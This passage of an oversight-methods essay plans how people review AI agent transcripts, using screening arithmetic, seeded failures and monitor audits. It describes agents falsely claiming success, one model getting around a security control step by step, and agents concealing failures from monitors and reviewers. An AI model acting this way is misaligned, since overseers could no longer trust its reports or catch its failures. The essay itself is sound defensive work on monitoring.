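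Reviewers would probably do worse in practice. Half the sequences in the benchmark were unethical, so nobody had to search for a rare failure. The researchers also excluded people who scored below 0.3. That cutoff is very low, since flagging every sequence would score 0.67, but excluding the weakest people still raises the average. A review team could not exclude its weakest reviewers this way without knowing the right answers.

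The annotators also agreed with one another less than their scores suggest. Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that corrects for chance agreement, averaged 0.46. If half the sequences they judged were unethical, two people who each scored 0.907 would have an alpha of about 0.6 or higher. The score may come from a more select group of annotators than the alpha does, or the sample may have been less evenly split between ethical and unethical sequences than the full benchmark.

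A direct test would need long transcripts with failures at known locations. Some could come from MALT (METR, 2025), a set of 10,919 labelled transcripts of agents doing software and research tasks. Before the test, a separate panel should confirm each failure and mark the passages that prove it. The panel should also check a sample of the supposedly normal transcripts, because if one contains an unnoticed failure, a correct flag would be counted as a false alarm.

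To measure the effect of length, researchers could place the same failure in a shorter and a longer version of a run, for example 10,000 and 100,000 words, and randomly assign each reviewer one version. The added material should come from the same kind of task so that it isn't obvious where it was inserted. Reviewers should have a fixed amount of time and their usual search tools, since few teams read long transcripts from start to finish. They should not see the monitor's verdict or a colleague's, and they should cite the passage that convinced them, so that flagging the wrong passage doesn't count as finding the failure.

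The main difficulty is making failures rare. In the Boston mammogram experiment, sensitivity was 88% when cancers were common and 70% when they were rare. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop that large, researchers would need about 80 readings of transcripts with failures in each group. The total number of readings depends on how rare the failures are:

| Share of transcripts with a failure | Readings needed | Time at one hour each |
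|---|---|---|
| 50% | 160 | 160 hours |
| 5% | 1,600 | 1,600 hours |
| 0.1% | 80,000 | 80,000 hours |

These figures assume that each reading is independent. If the same people judge many transcripts, or many people judge the same failure, the test needs more readings.

Comparing how reviewers do when 50% of transcripts contain failures with how they do when 5% do would take about 1,760 hours, or 88 hours each for 20 reviewers. It would take less time to follow the Boston researchers and add transcripts with known failures to normal work. A team that already reads 1,500 transcripts over a few months could add 80 of these, about 5% of the total, in 80 extra hours. A separate session in which half the transcripts contain failures would show how well the same people do when failures are common.

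Pistillo and colleagues propose that a company test the whole system by planting flaws throughout its agents' activity and counting how many get past both the monitors and the reviewers. Besides the threat images at airports, they cite American clinical laboratories, which must process samples whose results the regulator already knows. They caution that such tests probably overstate how much reviewers catch in ordinary work, because people behave differently when they suspect a test.

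Their measure would show how well the whole system works, but little about the reviewers unless enough planted flaws reached them. They report that Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week and that people read about 50 of them. If planted flaws were no more likely than other flags to reach a person, the monitors would have to flag about 160,000 planted flaws for people to read 80. To measure the reviewers, a team should put known failures directly among the transcripts the reviewers read.

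Giving each failure to two reviewers would also show how much the second reviewer adds. If each catches 70% of 80 failures and their misses are independent, both would miss about 7. If both missed 15 or more, the team would have strong evidence that its reviewers tend to miss the same failures. It could then read those transcripts to see whether the signs of failure were faint or both reviewers had looked in the wrong place.

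## A review plan for ten thousand transcripts

Suppose a team has 10,000 transcripts and 1,000 hours of reviewers' time. It has to decide which transcripts to read, and whether some of them deserve a second reviewer. The example below compares several ways to spend the time. All of its inputs are assumptions:

| Input | Assumed value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 20 among the 10,000 transcripts | Invented (the earlier example had 10) |
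| Reading time | Half an hour, so the team can afford 2,000 readings | Annotation studies of short transcripts |
| First reviewer | Catches 70% of the failures in the transcripts read | Breast screening |
| Second reviewer | Catches 30% of the failures the first missed | Close to the Dutch figure of 33% |
| Monitor | Its 1,000 highest-scoring transcripts contain 16 of the 20 failures | Invented, and probably optimistic |

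Half an hour is realistic only for fairly short transcripts. Annotators for *TRAIL* (2025), a collection of agent transcripts with the errors marked, averaged 30 minutes on a transcript from a test of general assistants and 40 minutes on one from a programming test. Each round of checking took another 20 minutes. *MAADBench* (2026), a test of software that detects faults in teams of agents, cites 27.5 minutes per annotator for a different collection, and reviewers for *Beyond Final Answers* needed only 8 to 12 minutes. But the failed web searches in *SearchAuditor* (2026) average 65,100 tokens, which would take more than three hours to read at 250 words a minute. At that length, 1,000 hours would allow only about 300 readings.

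### Four ways to spend 2,000 readings

The expected number of failures caught is the number in the transcripts the team reads, multiplied by the share that reviewers catch. One reviewer catches 70%, and two catch 79%, because the second catches 30% of the 30% that the first missed.

| Plan | Failures in the transcripts read | Share caught | Expected catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer reads a random 2,000 | 4 | 70% | 2.8 |
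| Two reviewers read a random 1,000 | 2 | 79% | 1.6 |
| Two reviewers read the top 1,000 | 16 | 79% | 12.6 |
| One reviewer reads the top 1,000 and a random 1,000 of the rest | 16.4 | 70% | 11.5 |

The choice of transcripts matters far more than the number of reviewers. With two reviewers, switching from random transcripts to the monitor's top tenth raises the catch from 1.6 to 12.6. Within the top tenth, adding a second reviewer raises it only from 11.2 to 12.6.

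A first reading catches 70% of the failures in a transcript, and a second catches another 9%. If two transcripts are equally likely to contain a failure, reading the unread one is almost eight times as useful as rereading the other. Second readings are worthwhile only for transcripts where failures are at least eight times as common as in the unread ones. In the example, failures are 36 times as common in the top tenth as in the rest, so the top tenth is worth reading twice.

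The same reasoning suggests a fifth plan, in which one reviewer reads the top 2,000 transcripts. This plan matches double reading of the top 1,000 if the next 1,000 contain two of the remaining four failures, and beats it if they contain three. A team could estimate how many failures the next 1,000 contain by running the monitor on known failures and counting how many rank just below the top tenth.

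These plans also create different amounts of work for the people who investigate flags. If each reviewer raises a false alarm on 3% of normal transcripts, independently of the other, double reading of the top 1,000 produces about 58 false alarms. Investigators would open between five and six transcripts for each failure found, compared with about 22 if one reviewer read a random 2,000. The advantage is probably smaller in practice, since normal transcripts with high scores are likely to look more suspicious than average.

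### How good the monitor has to be

Which of the two best plans finds more failures depends on the monitor. The table varies the number of failures in the monitor's top tenth and keeps the other assumptions the same. One reviewer reading a random 2,000 transcripts would find 2.8 failures in every row.

| Failures in the top tenth, of 20 | Two reviewers read the top 1,000 | One reads the top 1,000 and a random 1,000 of the rest |
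|---|---|---|
| 16 | 12.6 | 11.5 |
| 13 | 10.3 | 9.6 |
| 10 | 7.9 | 7.8 |
| 9 | 7.1 | 7.2 |
| 4 | 3.2 | 4.0 |
| 2 (no better than chance) | 1.6 | 2.8 |

Double reading is the better choice if the top tenth contains at least 10 of the 20 failures. If it contains 3 or fewer, double reading finds fewer failures than a single reviewer would find by reading transcripts at random.

The crossover point also depends on what share of the first reviewer's misses the second reviewer catches. If the share is only 12%, the English figure when every later cancer counts as a miss, the top tenth must contain at least 14 failures for double reading to be the better choice. At 66%, the English figure for the most clearly visible cancers, 6 failures are enough.

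Published monitors fall on both sides of these lines. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied customer-service agents that told customers a task was complete when the database showed otherwise. When each method could flag 10% of the runs, a simple classifier trained on word frequencies found 72% of these false claims and the best AI judge found 13%. At those rates, the top tenth in the example would contain about 14 failures with the classifier and fewer than 3 with the judge. The judges tended to believe confident closing messages. They were older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current ones may do better. The classifier also had the advantage of training on labelled runs from the same benchmark.

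*MAADBench* found a similar gap. Under the bell-curve model used earlier, a monitor that ranks 16 of 20 failures in its top tenth has an area under the ROC curve of about 0.93. The best detector trained on labelled faults reached 0.88, which corresponds to 13 failures in the top tenth. Versions of Gemma 4, an open model, scored 0.54 to 0.60 without any examples, which corresponds to fewer than 4.

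An AI auditor in *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) came close to the assumed monitor. It caught 81.5% of unsafe runs and wrongly flagged 11.8% of safe ones. In the example, it would flag about 1,200 transcripts, including 16 failures. A cheaper version used simple rules to decide when to call the auditor. It caught only 37% of unsafe runs at first, but 72.8% after the researchers tuned the rules and the auditor's instructions together, with half as many false alarms as the full auditor. A team therefore can't assume that its monitor will perform as well as someone else's version did.

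A monitor can also be good at finding one kind of problem and poor at another. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) built AI scanners for four kinds of flaw in tests of agents. With GPT-5.4, sensitivity ranged from 25% for unclear instructions about the answer's format to 93% for tasks an agent could pass by guessing. The true figures may be lower, because the human graders could see the scanners' output and may have overlooked some of the flaws the scanners missed.

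### What a clean audit can rule out

Suppose one reviewer checks the monitor by reading a random 1,000 of the 9,000 transcripts below the top tenth, and finds nothing. If a share *q* of the 9,000 contain a failure, the chance of this result is

(1 − 0.7*q*)^1,000

The 95% upper bound is the value of *q* at which this chance falls to 5%:

*q* ≈ 3 / (1,000 × 0.7) = 0.43%

That is about 39 failures among the 9,000 transcripts, or 37 by an exact calculation that allows for the audit covering a ninth of them. The example assumes only four, in which case the audit would find nothing 72% of the time. With 39, the monitor would have put 16 of 55 failures in its top tenth, which is 29% instead of 80%. A clean audit therefore doesn't show whether the monitor is excellent or poor.

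Random audits work much better for common problems than for rare ones. Mohl and colleagues calculate that finding no violations in about 75 transcripts rules out a rate above 5% if the reader catches 80% of violations. If the reader catches only 50%, it takes about 120 transcripts. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes checking whether people understand the research that AI does for them. If a quarter of these checks would fail, 17 random ones give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. With 20 failures in 10,000 transcripts and a reviewer who catches 70% of them, the same 99% chance takes nearly 3,000 readings, which is more than the whole budget.

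The audit can still detect a monitor that has stopped working. If the monitor's scores were no better than chance, the low-scoring transcripts would contain 18 failures, and the audit would have a 77% chance of finding at least one. *Comprehension Audits* recommends choosing some audits at random even when auditors have good leads, because trends are otherwise hard to interpret. Reviewers can also pool results from successive batches, provided the agents and the monitor have not changed much.

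If the audit finds a failure, the team should weight it by the number of transcripts it represents, as Mohl and colleagues do. The audit covers a ninth of the low-scoring transcripts, so each audited transcript represents nine. After allowing for the 30% of failures that reviewers miss, one failure found suggests about 13 in total, with a 95% interval from 1 to about 70.

### Step 1: draw the transcripts and add known failures

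Double reading of the top 1,000 has the highest expected catch of the four plans, but the team would learn nothing about the monitor's misses and little about its reviewers' misses. The allocation below gives up about 0.7 of an expected failure to learn something about both:

| Readings | Use |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | First reading of the top 1,000 transcripts |
| 400 | Second reading of the highest-scoring 400 |
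| 500 | Random audit of the other 9,000 |
| 100 | Two readings each of 50 seeded cases |

Reviewers would catch about 11.9 real failures on average, or slightly more if the failures are concentrated in the highest-scoring 400. If they find no failures in the smaller audit, the upper bound is 77 failures instead of 39, so the team would need to combine several batches before drawing conclusions about the monitor.

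The team should shuffle all these transcripts together and hide the monitor's scores, so that reviewers don't expect the low-scoring ones to be normal.

Fifty seeded cases, each read by two people, would measure the reviewers' average sensitivity to within about 11 percentage points. They would also show how often both reviewers miss the same case. Both would miss the same 4 or 5 of the 50 if their misses were independent, but 10 or 11 under the assumptions here. With ten seeded cases for each of five kinds of failure, the team could spot a kind that almost everyone misses but could not estimate sensitivity precisely for any one kind.

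Finding 50 good seeds is hard. At one failure per 500 transcripts, the team would have to review 25,000 transcripts without missing a failure to collect 50 real ones. Mohl and colleagues tried to create violations by giving agents access to the correct answers, but many agents did the work honestly anyway, and some still failed the task. When the researchers instructed agents to reveal that they had the answers, the scanners flagged nearly every case, but those cases were much less realistic. So someone needs to confirm that each artificial failure really happened, that the log contains evidence of it, and that it isn't too easy to spot.

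A team could also corrupt the output of a test or a search tool, as Adeniji and colleagues did with their calculator, and keep the runs in which the agent falsely claimed to have checked the result.

These seeds make up 5% of the readings, which is probably too few to improve detection, since seeds made up at least a sixth of the workload in the letter searches by Becker and colleagues. Their final experiment suggests that seeding works by making targets seem more common, and that feedback alone doesn't explain the benefit. To reach a sixth here, the team would have to replace 233 second readings with seeds. It would catch about 0.9 more failures if sensitivity rose by 8 points, roughly the increase in the letter searches, and about 0.3 fewer if sensitivity didn't change. That seems worth trying for a team with enough seeds, although nobody has tested it on transcripts.

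### Step 2: split long logs into segments

A reviewer should give a verdict on each segment of a long log as well as on the whole. The log can be divided, for example, at the end of planning, the start of each sub-agent's work and the final report. Possible verdicts are "failure", "suspicious", "nothing seen" and "not read". Without "not read", a pass for the whole transcript would hide the fact that a reviewer had skipped the middle.

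A single verdict can also hide problems in a run that ended well. *Annotrace* (2026), a tool for labelling agents' steps, describes a run that reached the correct answer but included wasted searches and a check whose result the agent contradicted.

Segments are a better unit than single steps, because people often can't agree on exactly where a run went wrong. In *LongRCA Bench* (2026), 22 computer science students looked for the step that originally caused each run to fail. Pairs of annotators chose the same step 40% of the time, and 38% of the pairs were more than 20 steps apart. Their task was harder than finding any sign of a failure, but a team that required agreement on the exact step would still create many meaningless disagreements.

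Reviewers also need to judge the transcript as a whole. OpenAI reports that its long-running model got around a security control through a series of steps that could each look acceptable on its own. Reviewers should therefore finish by asking what the steps achieved together and whether the user had authorised that result.

Only the overall verdict should trigger escalation. If a reviewer raised a false alarm on 3% of segments, about 26% of normal ten-segment transcripts would contain at least one false alarm. A colleague can use the segment verdicts to see where to look.

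### Step 3: record verdicts blind

Reviewers should see the task, the agent's permissions and the log, but not the monitor's score, a colleague's verdict or an AI's draft labels. They should lock in their verdicts, suspicion scores and supporting passages before discussing them with each other, for the reasons given in "Independent reading against consensus reading".

Blinding is practical on a modest scale. For *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026), two groups of people labelled the same 150 runs without seeing each other's labels or the AI models' labels. Blinding is harder with very long logs. The *SearchAuditor* team had Claude Opus 4.6 suggest where each run went wrong, and one annotator then checked the suggestions and could change or reject them.

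A team that can't read everything without AI help should at least read the random audit and the seeded cases without it. Those readings are meant to measure the monitor and the reviewers, and an AI's suggestions would make the results hard to interpret. *Annotrace* can have a model answer the same questions as the human reviewer, which would make it easy to compare their answers once the reviewer's are locked.

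### Step 4: settle disagreements

If even one reviewer strongly suspects a serious failure, the transcript is escalated. A third reviewer settles other disagreements after reading the cited segment and enough of the surrounding log to understand what happened.

*TRAJDEBUG* (2026) used the opposite rule. Three people inspected each step, and it counted as an error only if all three marked it and gave a reason based on evidence. This is sensible for building a dataset with few doubtful labels, but it would be a bad way to search for rare failures, because three reviewers who each catch 70% of them and miss independently would all flag only 34%.

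*TRAJDEBUG* also rejected vague reasons such as "the agent seems off-track". A review team should likewise ask for a more specific reason, but keep the flag if the reviewer can't give one. A vague suspicion may be the only sign of an unfamiliar failure, and a third reviewer might be able to say what is wrong.

### Step 5: reopen old transcripts after an incident

Screening services re-examine a woman's earlier mammograms after an interval cancer. A review team can re-examine earlier transcripts when a customer complains, an engineer finds damage or another team reports a new kind of failure. This is only possible if the team has kept each transcript, the monitor's version and score, and every reviewer's original verdict.

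Two people who don't know about the incident should first reread the transcript, mixed in with ordinary ones. They then learn what happened and look again. The incident belongs in one of three groups, each of which calls for a different response:

- **No evidence in the log.** The team needs to record more of what the agent does.
- **Faint evidence.** The transcript may be useful for training reviewers, but missing it was not necessarily a mistake.
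- **Clear evidence.** The team should find out whether the monitor scored it too low, a reviewer missed it or someone dismissed a correct flag.

One incident often means similar ones have gone unnoticed, so the team should then search its other old transcripts for the same kind of failure and add confirmed examples to its seeds.

OpenAI also tested new safeguards by replaying a small set of the situations in which its long-running model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low-severity. The model doesn't always repeat its behaviour in a replay, so a team should also run the new monitor on the original transcripts.

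### Objection: transcripts have no biopsy

The plan borrows heavily from breast screening, and there are good reasons to doubt the comparison. The most basic is that a biopsy can confirm a cancer, while a reviewer's judgment of a transcript can often be checked only against another person's opinion of the same text.

Some failures, though, can be checked independently. Advani used a set of simulated personal apps in which agents record "success" or "fail" in a database, while separate tests check what the agents changed. In 1,425 of the 1,879 failed runs with a recorded status, the agent had written "success". Nobody had to interpret the agent's messages to establish that. Adeniji and colleagues replayed every recorded tool call in 10,881 transcripts and got the same outputs each time.

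Access to the original environment may also help people agree. Annotators for *CodeTracer* (2026) had the correct solution and could run the code to resolve unclear cases. Two people labelled a sample, and their Cohen's kappa for the step where the run went wrong was 0.73, which implies at least 73% agreement. Agreement in *LongRCA Bench* was 40%, although the runs and annotators also differed.

These checks can show what an agent did and whether its report was accurate, but not why it acted. In some of Adeniji and colleagues' runs, the calculator returned a wrong number and the agent continued with the right one without commenting or recalculating. Reviewers can't tell from the log whether the model noticed the error. The comparison with screening is therefore stronger for false reports and unauthorised actions than for deception, which depends on intent. Reviewers can avoid some of this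 difficulty by judging whether a statement matched the evidence and recording their view of the motive separately.

### Objection: nobody can list every kind of failure

Radiologists look for a well-studied set of signs, but an agent may fail in ways nobody has anticipated. Seeds don't help with these failures, because a team can only seed failures it has thought of. The 70% sensitivity in the example may also be far too high for unfamiliar failures. If reviewers caught only 10% of some unexpected kind, an audit of 1,000 low-scoring transcripts could find none even if there were about 270 among the 9,000.

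Teams can make surprises easier to notice. Dubois and colleagues suggest giving AI monitors an "other" category with room for an explanation, and human reviewers could have the same option. Teams can also search for a problem's effects. In a post on its alignment blog, OpenAI describes looking for conversations in which the user's mood worsened and having AI judges check whether the model had done something misaligned. This can uncover problems that nobody has named, but only if users notice that something is wrong.

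These methods reduce the problem without removing it. A sensitivity estimate should therefore always name the kinds of failure it covers.

### Objection: agents may hide what they do

The most serious weakness of the comparison with radiology is that an agent might hide its failures, whereas a tumour doesn't adapt to the radiologist. The agent might learn which actions trigger a monitor, or write an innocent explanation that misleads both the monitor and the reviewer. Both would then tend to miss the same failures, and those are the ones that matter most.

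Suppose an agent concealed 5 of the 20 failures so well that they scored no differently from normal transcripts. On average, the top-scoring tenth would contain 0.5 of these failures, and a random 1,000 of the remaining transcripts would contain another 0.5. A team that read both sets would therefore read about one of the five, and the reviewer would still have to recognise it as a failure.

Airport security is a closer comparison here, since smugglers do try to hide weapons. Transcript teams could borrow from it by having skilled colleagues create seeds meant to get past the monitor and the reviewers. They should also keep records that the agent can't alter, such as network traffic and database changes, and compare them with the agent's account of what it did. Neither measure is guaranteed to catch an agent that hides its actions better than those colleagues do, so the numbers in the example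 apply only to failures that agents make no special effort to hide.

### Objection: nobody can take in a transcript at a glance

A mammogram reader can see all four images at once, while a transcript reader reads the text in order. Findings about reading sessions and breaks therefore don't transfer directly to transcript review, as "Reader fatigue: the English trial of reading order" explains.

Summaries could give reviewers something closer to an overview. In *LongRCA Bench*, annotators used AI-written descriptions of each part of a run to navigate it. The descriptions did not include a diagnosis of what had gone wrong, and annotators still had to support their answers with evidence from the original log. This seems safer than showing reviewers an AI verdict, although they are unlikely to look for an event that the summary leaves out.

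The plan's arithmetic uses only the reading time, the sensitivity and the distribution of failures, so it doesn't depend on how people take in a case. A team can replace the assumed values with its own. For example, if a reading takes three and a quarter hours, the team can give about 300 of the top 1,000 transcripts a first reading. If the 16 failures are spread evenly among the 1,000, it would find 3 or 4.

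### Objection: reviewers lack a radiologist's training and practice

English mammogram readers must judge at least 5,000 cases a year, and a reader who meets that minimum sees about 44 detected cancers. Reading 5,000 transcripts at half an hour each would take 2,500 hours, well over a normal working year, and at the example's failure rate they would contain about 10 failures. Reviewers can't gain comparable experience from ordinary work.

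Practice on known cases can help prepare reviewers. The *LongRCA Bench* annotators practised on 100 runs before they began, and the *TRAJDEBUG* annotators also had a training round. But agreement in *LongRCA Bench* was low even after this practice, so training doesn't make hard judgements easy. Seeded transcripts give reviewers continuing practice and show who needs more help.

Teams can also consider experience when assigning second readings. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), a collection of tasks for testing agents, each task needed one review by a senior reviewer or at least two by junior reviewers. English screening guidelines similarly recommend pairing inexperienced readers with experienced ones, though Quinn and colleagues note that this is hard to arrange in a busy unit.

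The example supports a second reading for more of the transcripts read by weaker reviewers. If the first reviewer catches only 50% of failures and a second catches 30% of the misses, double reading of the top 1,000 finds 10.4 failures. Single reading of the top 1,000 and a random 1,000 of the rest finds 8.2. With this weaker first reviewer, double reading finds more failures if the monitor's top tenth contains at least 6 of the 20, compared with at least 10 when the first reviewer catches 70%.
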